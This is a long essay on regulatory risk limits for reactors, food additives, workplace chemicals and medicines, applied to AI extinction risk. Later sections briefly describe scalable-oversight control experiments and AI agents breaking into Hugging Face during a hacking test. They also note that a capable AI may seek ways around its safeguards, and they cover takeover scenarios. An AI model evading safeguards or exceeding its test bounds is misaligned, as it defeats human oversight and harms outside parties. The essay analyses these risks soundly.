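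In July 2026, the NRC kept the model and rejected the idea of a dose below which radiation counts as completely safe, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains. It still proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which requires stricter precautions as doses approach the limits. The proposal keeps the main yearly limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, though it would allow some workers higher doses in special circumstances and loosen some thresholds for public doses and releases. These changes are far smaller than the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2025), a campaign group, had feared. It had warned that the order could lead to public exposures 100 to 1,000 times higher than the current limits allow.

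The limits alone are less protective than they may sound. A common estimate, based on the linear model, is that 100 rem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of fatal cancer. By that estimate, a neighbour who received the full 0.1 rem every year would run a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is 25 times the NRC's cancer objective. A worker who received 5 rem every year would run a yearly risk of about 1 in 400, well inside Britain's intolerable region. Actual doses are usually far lower, partly because of ALARA.

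The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a rule that drivers must stay under the speed limit and also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. He argues, in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), that this leaves reactor designers unsure what to do, at a time when AI data centres urgently need electricity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to protect people. Nieh is right that "reasonable" is vague, but many American states do require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit, because that limit can be too fast in fog or on ice.

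The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the expected date for the final radiation rule. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, as McDermott reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026).

Other changes affect who checks a reactor and how quickly. A November 2026 rule sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which drafted the first numerical goals in 1980. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would stop regularly reviewing the NRC's safety research and would no longer be able to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90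 days. These changes to the committee's work take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

The NRC is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The agency says it will still review every design independently and that applicants must meet the same safety requirements. But a reviewer may help most by noticing a flood or a shared fuel supply that the applicant left out, so losing experienced reviewers could make a reactor more dangerous even if the numerical targets stay the same.

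## What does "safe" mean for food and medicines?

Regulators of aircraft and reactors decide how rare a disaster must be. In 1958 the US Congress set a stricter standard for food by banning any additive that causes cancer, however small the risk. Much of the rule is still in force, so there are nearly seventy years of evidence about how an absolute standard works in practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, also approves medicines that will kill some of the patients who take them.

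### The Delaney Clause

Before 1958, the FDA had to show that a food was unsafe. The Food Additives Amendment moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer, who now needed approval before selling a new additive. According to EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws*, "safe" meant a "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result.

Congress then added a stricter sentence, named after New York congressman James Delaney. It forbids the FDA to treat an additive as safe if appropriate tests show that the additive causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA had recently allowed food to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. Delaney responded, "That door should be slammed shut and locked," a remark Judge Mary Schroeder later quoted in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a total ban seemed the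 only safe course. In 1960 Congress passed a nearly identical clause for food colours.

Under the general standard, officials find the largest dose that does animals no harm, divide it by a safety factor (often 100), and check that people eat less than the result. Under the Delaney Clause, they ask only whether the additive causes cancer, no matter how little of it people eat or how small the risk is.

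### Smaller traces and more carcinogens

Supporters of the Delaney Clause expected it to affect few substances. In 1957 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who favoured a ban could name only four additives, eight colours and three classes of contaminant as likely targets. Merrill (1988), who had been the FDA's chief lawyer in the 1970s, explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* why the supporters were wrong.

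As chemists became much better at detecting traces of chemicals, a food that had not changed could turn out to contain a carcinogen. Until the mid-1950s, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. Between 1930 and 1979, the smallest amounts they could measure shrank by a factor of up to ten million. A survey of 120 foods in the early 1980s found 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels older methods would probably have missed.

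Toxicologists also found more carcinogens. About 60% of the roughly 200 chemicals tested in one federal programme caused cancer in rodents, although the programme had picked suspicious chemicals and used very high doses. Other researchers found natural carcinogens in grilled meat, fermented drinks and the mould that grows on peanuts. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed about a third of cancers to diet but no more than 1% to additives. The additives' share might have been larger without the ban, but it suggests that a stricter ban could not have prevented many more cancers.

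By 1988 the FDA had used the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. Its officials had found ways around it. They decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not "additives", because the pollutants served no purpose in the food. They allowed selenium in animal feed because it caused tumours only at doses that also badly damaged the liver. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both caused cancer in animals. It estimated that the risks to people were at most 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million, and argued that it could ignore such trivial risks. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial but found that Congress had made no exception for such risks.

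### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA announced it would ban saccharin because a Canadian study had found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of it. The FDA said a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to get a similar dose. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many diabetics and dieters protested. According to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*, the agency offered in April to let shops sell saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared food and drink.

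The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (U.S. Congress, 1977) barred the FDA for 18 months from banning saccharin and required a label warning that it had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress extended the moratorium to June 1981 (U.S. Congress, 1980), and further extensions followed. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a reaction in rats' urine that does not happen in people. The FDA dropped its proposed ban in 1991, and a law signed in December 2000 removed the warning label (Food Engineering, *Congress clears saccharin*, 2003).

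The ban would have removed a product that now appears harmless, but nobody knew that in 1977, when Congress took the risk of keeping it on sale. The general safety standard was also an obstacle to keeping saccharin on the market. Merrill points out that the FDA had always read that standard, like the clause, as forbidding it to consider an additive's benefits. Even under a more flexible cancer rule, the FDA would have given no weight to the diabetics who wanted a sweetener.

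Some activists supported the ban. Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* blamed the food industry for getting people hooked on sugar and argued for measures stronger than the clause.

### Pesticides and Red No. 3

The clause also covered pesticides that became more concentrated when a crop was processed, as when grapes are dried into raisins. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to allow four such pesticides, although they caused cancer, because the risk was negligible. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the EPA generally used "negligible" to mean at most one extra case of cancer per million people over a lifetime. About 400,000 of every million Americans would get cancer anyway.

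In *Les v. Reilly*, Schroeder and two other judges ruled that the EPA could not make this exception, however sensible it might be, and that only Congress could change the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. Former EPA head William Reilly warned that growers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. EPA officials expected the ruling to affect at least 32 pesticides.

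The rule was also inconsistent. A farmer might be able to spray a pesticide on tomatoes for salad but not on tomatoes for sauce. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Pesticide War Cease-Fire* complained that the clause was impossibly strict about cancer but did nothing about pesticides that damage nerves or cause reproductive disorders.

In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and gave them a new standard. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, considers this perhaps the most striking provision of the new law. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from all of a person's exposure to the pesticide, including through drinking water. The standard covers every kind of harm and normally requires an extra tenfold safety margin for children. For cancer, the EPA still uses a lifetime risk of about one in a million as the benchmark. The new law was therefore looser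 than the old one on tiny cancer risks but stricter on several other risks.

The Delaney Clause still applies to additives and colours. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of Red No. 3, a dye in sweets, cakes and some pills. High doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Tests found no cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the FDA concluded that the dye meets the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm but that the agency had to ban it anyway "as a matter of law". It estimated that the heaviest consumers take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while male rats showed no relevant effect at 35.8 milligrams, about 143 times as much. The order gives the margin as 210, which does not match those two figures. The ban takes effect for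 food on 15 January 2027 and for medicines people swallow a year later.

### Arguments for and against a flat ban

The cosmetic dyes of 1986 provide the best evidence that a flat ban resists lobbying. A congressional committee found that the FDA's commissioner and staff were at first unwilling to approve them. According to Merrill, the White House budget office appears to have played a significant and perhaps decisive part in the approval. The Justice Department then reportedly insisted that the commissioner withdraw his statements that the dyes caused cancer. Under a standard of "reasonable certainty", officials could have yielded to this pressure by adjusting a risk estimate, and a court would probably have deferred to them. Under the Delaney clause, the size of the risk was irrelevant, and a court overturned the approvals. Companies and consumers can still lobby Congress for an exception,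 as they did over saccharin, but politicians must then vote for it in public.

A flat ban also requires less knowledge. To estimate the danger to a person who eats a trace of dye, scientists must extrapolate from rats on enormous doses, and different assumptions can produce very different answers. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress that the government would ask for a new law if scientists ever found a reliable way to identify safe doses. A ban is a reasonable response to this uncertainty when people lose little by giving up the product. A cake without Red No. 3 tastes the same, but giving up saccharin looked like a much bigger loss because there was no other artificial sweetener to buy.

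But the clause has been harder to enforce than its wording suggests. By 1990 the FDA had concluded that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics. It allowed the dye in food for another 35 years, until a petition from campaigners forced it to decide. Officials who thought the rule foolish also had a reason to interpret words like "additive" in unusual ways, and such interpretations are harder for the public to follow than an openly stated risk limit of one in a million.

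### The benzene ruling

The 1970 law on workplace safety left more room for argument. It required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set standards for toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible", no worker's health would suffer materially. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe and set each limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in the air to 1.

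In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit. Four of the nine justices reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call driving a car unsafe. They concluded that OSHA had to find a significant risk under the existing limit before lowering it. A fifth justice voted against the new limit because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power.

Three of the four gave an illustration that regulators still use. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, but they are not directly comparable because the first is for a single drink and the second is for regular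 exposure. Someone who had five such drinks a day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 8,000, which is about one-eighth of the risk from the vapour. A limit on risk therefore means little unless it specifies the period or number of exposures it covers.

The same three justices put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. For food additives, Congress had put that burden on the manufacturer. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, but it had refused to estimate the risk. An industry witness had calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most about 1 in 2,000, which is not far from the justices' example of a significant risk.

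OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after workers had spent nine more years under the looser limit. Open Casebook notes that OSHA's later rules all tried to follow the justices' reasoning. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that nothing in the law really required numbers, and that demanding them when the science is uncertain makes agencies choose between doing nothing and pretending to know more than they do. The benzene case supports the first half of this criticism, but it also shows that an estimate can be good enough to act on long before it is precise.

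### How regulators judge a medicine

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan finds that governments regulating high-risk industries commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its risks when deciding how much risk to accept. American law on food additives is an exception because it bars the FDA from considering an additive's benefits. For medicines, the FDA's main task is to weigh benefits against risks.

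The FDA approves cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug that causes cancer in both people and animals, because it can save patients who already have cancer. But if a manufacturer coloured the pill with Red No. 3, the FDA would have to object to the dye.

The FDA has no fixed numerical limit on the risk a medicine may carry. Its reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, what harm it does, and whether doctors can reduce that harm. They approve a drug for a particular use in a particular group of patients. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, when doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. The drug was still as dangerous to a foetus, but its new use could justify the risk that remained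 under those rules.

Manufacturers gather the evidence in stages, so that few people are exposed while little is known:

- **Before human trials,** they test the drug in the laboratory and in animals.
- **Phase 1** usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers start with a low dose and raise it while they watch for side effects.
- **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients. Researchers look for signs that the drug works and choose a dose.
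- **Phase 3** typically involves several hundred to a few thousand patients. Researchers assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment.

The manufacturer must justify each move to the next stage, and can stop after any stage. An ethics committee must also approve each trial, and participants must agree to take part after researchers explain the risks.

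Doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale, because a trial of a few thousand people can easily miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. The FDA can then change the label, restrict who may prescribe the drug, or seek its withdrawal. Approval is therefore provisional, though most people who call a medicine "safe" probably don't realise this.

### RotaShield and natalizumab

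Two products that the FDA approved in 1998 and 2004 show why the size of a risk does not by itself determine whether it is acceptable. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The difference could easily have been chance. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, doctors had reported 15 cases, and health officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Experts later agreed that the risk was about 1 in 10,000.

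Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, when patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. A review of about 3,000 trial patients found three cases, or roughly 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment. The FDA allowed sales to resume in June 2006.

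| | RotaShield | Natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Healthy infants | Adults with multiple sclerosis |
| Main danger | Bowel obstruction, usually treatable | Brain infection, often fatal or disabling |
| Estimated risk | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Decision | Withdrawn in 1999 | Returned to market in 2006 |

Regulators therefore accepted a harm that was ten times as likely and much worse. Natalizumab's greater benefit only partly explains this. Over two years, disability worsened in 17% of patients who took it, compared with 29% of those who did not. That meant 120 fewer patients per 1,000 got worse, for one case of PML. In the United States, rotavirus hospitalized about 1 in 70 children, so vaccinating 10,000 infants might have prevented about a hundred hospital stays, for one bowel obstruction. By this crude count, each product prevented about a hundred bad outcomes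 for every one it caused.

The bad outcomes were not equally serious, and much of the difference between the two cases comes from the patients' alternatives. An American child with rotavirus could usually recover with fluids, in hospital if necessary, and only a few dozen a year died. Damage from multiple sclerosis is often permanent, and the older drugs prevented only about a third of relapses, while natalizumab prevented about two-thirds. When the FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market, it recommended the drug mainly for patients who had tried the other treatments without success or could not tolerate them.

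In poorer countries, the same comparison would have favoured RotaShield. Worldwide, about 1 in 300 children died of rotavirus before the age of five. If the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 16 lives per 10,000 children and caused one bowel obstruction. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, children would have been far safer with the vaccine than without it. But its manufacturer had withdrawn it, and health officials in poorer countries were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected. Two replacements arrived in 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. Later monitoring linked them to a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants, and they stayed in use.

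People also demand more safety from a vaccine than from a drug, partly because the recipients are healthy and the benefit is harder to notice. A patient on natalizumab is already ill and may notice that the relapses have stopped. A vaccinated infant is healthy, and most infants would never have needed hospital treatment for rotavirus. Parents don't know when the vaccine has prevented a serious infection, but they may well blame it if their child develops an obstruction a week later. Officials also worried that such cases would make parents distrust other vaccines. The infants still gained on average, so these concerns are a weaker reason for withdrawal than the availability of treatment.

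Patients could also consent to natalizumab. Some with multiple sclerosis asked the FDA's advisers to bring it back, knowing that it might kill them. The FDA required each patient to enrol in a programme and sign a form acknowledging the risk of PML, and nurses checked for warning signs before every monthly infusion. Patients who changed their minds could stop. Later, a blood test for the virus that causes PML let patients base their consent on a more personal estimate of their risk, from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, instead of an average.

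Infants cannot consent, so their parents decide for them, and most rely on official advice that is the same for every child. Consent also does not make every risk acceptable, since the FDA refuses to approve many drugs that desperate patients would take. A patient can accept the risk of natalizumab without anyone else's permission only because her treatment does not endanger other people.

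## Can these standards be carried over to a risk of human extinction?

Anyone who builds a superintelligence may endanger everyone else. Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because people living near a reactor also face a danger they didn't choose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has used the risk people accept from reactors to work out how much risk of extinction they should accept from AI. He concludes that the risk from AI is at least 100,000 times too high.

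### Russell's comparison

Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes the fullest version of the argument, which has four steps:

1. People accept a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown.
2. Extinction is worse, so the acceptable chance of it must be somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion.
3. Leaders of AI companies estimate the danger from AI at 10% to 25%.
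4. AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

The estimates are 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Russell also gave a limit, derived differently, in sworn pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 for Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a profit-making company. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The quoted testimony credits the 25% estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu, probably a mistake for Dario Amodei, whose name sounds similar and to whom Whitworth attributes the same figure. The judge later barred testimony about extinction scenarios from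 the trial itself, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

Russell's numbers change from one occasion to the next. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he told a conference in Munich that the accepted risk of a meltdown was one in a million and that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. In New Delhi he went back to one in ten million but gave the factor as "10 to 50 million" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). He told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero.

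The largest factors seem to come from dividing a total probability by a yearly limit. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives 10 million, but hardly anyone claims a 10% chance of extinction every year. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance above 10% over the next ten years. If the yearly chance x is constant and the ten-year total is exactly 10%, then (1 − x)^10 = 0.9, and x is about 1%. That is a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million, and ten million times his stricter limit of one in a billion.

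### Where the nuclear figure comes from

None of the regulators' core-damage targets described earlier is close to one in ten million a year. The American target is one in 10,000, and Canada and Finland ask for one in 100,000 from new plants. Some manufacturers calculate a core-damage frequency below one in a million for their latest designs, but regulators don't require it. One in ten million matches the British nuclear regulator's objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people, but a meltdown may not kill anyone. The regulator's limit for accidents that deadly is also 100 times looser than its objective.

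Russell assumes that the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. If we apply that assumption to the American target, the limit for extinction is between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A 1% yearly risk is 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than that.

But that assumption is much too lenient, because extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as the accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. The two errors have opposite effects on Russell's limit, so it may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from nuclear regulation.

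Nuclear targets also apply to each reactor separately. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors exactly met the American target, core damage would occur at one of them every 23 years on average. That is tolerable because the other 439 would keep running. Humanity can die out only once, so a limit on extinction risk has to cover all AI developers combined.

The asteroid comparison avoids these problems. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is presumably the source of the figure in Russell's testimony. But it isn't obvious why a company should be allowed to double a natural risk. The American nuclear safety goals let a plant add only 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face, and the same rule would lower the limit for AI to one in 100 billion. Including nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the background risk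 would loosen the limit.

### Estimates of the risk

In September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Russell says that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of being shot, so the comparison is fairly accurate if the companies' leaders are right about the risk.

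Their estimates don't all measure the same thing. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25% as the probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could fall far short of extinction. Other estimates assume that somebody builds AGI. Russell gives a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs will arrive before investors lose patience. Someone who accepted that figure and a 25% chance of extinction if AGI is built would put the risk from this wave of investment at about 6%. That lowers the estimate by a factor of about four, which hardly matters when the gap is a factor of a million.

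Estimates of the risk depend on whose opinion we use. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

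| Estimate | Average risk per year | Multiple of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | About 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 5% in 100 years (AI researchers) | About 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts in the tournament) | About 1 in 2,600 | 40,000 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | About 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |

Even the least worried group's estimate is thousands of times above Russell's limit. But these figures are opinions, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions. Superforecasters have good records on elections and wars, but they did badly on AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. They could still be right about extinction, since being good at mathematics doesn't necessarily make an AI lethal.

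### Extending the British criterion

The HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people may seem a better starting point than a meltdown. To extend it to an accident that kills N people, we can write:

yearly limit = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

The exponent a determines how much stricter the limit gets as the number of deaths rises. If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If a = 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. Dutch planners have used an exponent of 2 for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, because they wanted to be especially careful about large accidents.

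About 8.2 billion people are alive, so an accident that killed everyone would be 164 million times as deadly as one that killed 50. The table gives the resulting limits, along with two that involve no scaling.

| Rule | Yearly limit for extinction |
|---|---|
| The 50-death criterion exactly as written | 1 in 5,000 |
| The HSE's limit on the risk to any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| The 50-death criterion with a = 1 | 1 in 820 billion |
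| The 50-death criterion with a = 1.5 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| The 50-death criterion with a = 2 | 1 in 130 quintillion |

The criterion covers "50 or more" deaths, so as written it allows a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, although the HSE obviously never intended this. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 2%.

The limits at the bottom of the table are no more sensible. With a = 1, the rule permits an average of one death per century. That may suit a single industrial site, but it would be extremely strict for a technology that the whole world uses, since road traffic kills more than a million people every year. With a = 2, the rule permits extinction only once in a period about ten billion times the age of the universe, a risk that no evidence could distinguish from zero.

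The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the exponent, which reflects a judgement about how much worse one huge disaster is than many small ones. The HSE made that judgement for accidents on the scale of an oil refinery fire. Its judgement gives us no reason to choose an exponent of 1 rather than 2 for human extinction, and the choice changes the limit by a factor of 164 million.

A 1% yearly risk of extinction breaks all five limits. It is 100 times the HSE's limit for one member of the public, even though that limit ignores everyone else who would die at the same time. So anyone who believes the Anthropic researcher's estimate can call the risk intolerable by British standards without deciding how bad extinction is. The superforecasters' estimate of one in 20,000 is within the first two limits but exceeds the other three. Anyone who believes that estimate has to decide whether extinction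 is worse than eight billion separate deaths, and by how much.

### Earlier limits on ending the world

Physicists have faced a version of this problem at least twice, first during the war, when they worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

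No one is likely to have calculated such a probability. The physicists' 1946 report gives no odds, and Hans Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible, not merely unlikely. Compton may have been describing his own confidence in the calculation.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-wrote the plans for provably safe AI, called on AI companies to calculate the same kind of figure before they build superintelligence. He and three students named it the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an all-powerful AI. Tegmark estimated it at about 90%. The Guardian's report of his proposal gave Compton's limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than three in one million.

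Tegmark and his students tried to measure the risk instead of relying on opinion. They had AI models play games in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, such as a debate or a search for hidden flaws in code, and fitted curves to the results. They measured the difference in ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, the supervisor succeeded at most about 52% of the time. This is useful evidence about one method of control. Using it to calculate a probability of losing control of the world requires assuming that a superintelligence would behave like the models in the games and that people would have no other defence.

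The second case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened in New York State in 2000. Some people feared that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that particles from space had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and that the Moon had survived them without an atmosphere to shield it. From such facts they calculated upper bounds on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth.

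Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, examined these bounds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). One group's main bound was one in 50 million, which, with six billion people alive, allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. No laboratory could get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about one in a quadrillion a year to be consistent with the rules on radiation hazards, even without counting the lives of future generations.

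Kent objected that the physicists had presented their upper bounds on the risk as reassuring without asking what level of risk would be acceptable. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. An upper bound is only the most the risk could be, and the physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far smaller.

But theoretical reasons can't easily support a figure like one in a quadrillion either. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains why. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a quadrillion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Expert physicists do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen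 bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of about six million tons of TNT. It had the force of 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### How AI differs from a reactor

Aircraft and nuclear regulators can compare their limits with a history of accidents. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the absence of deaths from it is no evidence that it would be safe. Existing AI has caused smaller incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. After a partial failure at a reactor, analysts can work out which further failures would have melted the core and how likely those were. Nobody can do this for the Hugging Face incident, because nobody knows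 what sequence of events would lead from a break-in to extinction.

The estimates of AI risk are also harder to criticise than nuclear risk assessments. A reactor's calculated core-damage frequency includes plenty of guesswork, but the analyst has to write down each step, so a reviewer can point out an omission, such as flooding. When someone says that the chance of extinction is 20%, there are usually no steps to check.

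Regulators could accept crude limits because they could correct their mistakes, as they did with the 737 MAX and RotaShield. Russell compares superintelligence to an untested plane that the whole world boards and that will never land. He says that nobody should board it without being "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job. This demand for certainty conflicts with his figure of one in 100 million, but the analogy also supports a weaker requirement, that most of the evidence must come before take-off. Less capable systems may fail first and give a warning. Russell told Whitworth that the head of one AI company thinks a Chernobyl-scale disaster is the best anyone can hope for, because governments won't regulate AI without one.

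Unlike a pump or a valve, a capable AI may also look for ways around its safeguards. When an engineer multiplies the failure rates of two backup systems, she assumes that nothing is trying to disable both. Nuclear regulators drop this assumption for sabotage. They specify the number, weapons and training of the attackers that a power plant's guards must be able to defeat, rather than setting a maximum frequency for attacks. This may be a better model for controlling AI than a core-damage target, although it requires somebody to specify in advance what the attacker can do.

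Finally, extinction leaves nobody outside the affected area. After Fukushima, people elsewhere in Japan could shelter those who had fled, compensate them and change the rules for other plants. Even after a disaster that killed 99% of humanity, the survivors might rebuild. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit for extinction than for a disaster that leaves survivors, but it doesn't determine how much stricter the limit should be.

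### The sceptics

In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of apocalypse argue that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they are used to checking how a predicted disaster is supposed to happen. They criticize a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, that tried to rule out ways AI could kill everyone. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. It did not rule out an AI secretly manufacturing vast quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The two writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

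The two writers are right that a nuclear war would be intolerable even if some people survived it. But developers will find a standard harder to meet if it covers catastrophes as well as extinction. More sequences of events end in 800 million deaths than in eight billion, so the probability is higher, while a limit scaled to the number of deaths is only ten times looser. Russell would presumably agree with the two writers, since he told NDTV that he has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence".

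The Breakthrough Journal article also points out that the alarming incidents happened while developers were deliberately testing their models' limits. It compares this to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to find out when it will fail. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had intentionally switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The incident is therefore weak evidence about those products, but it is better evidence about whether developers can contain a test, because Hugging Face was not taking part in one.

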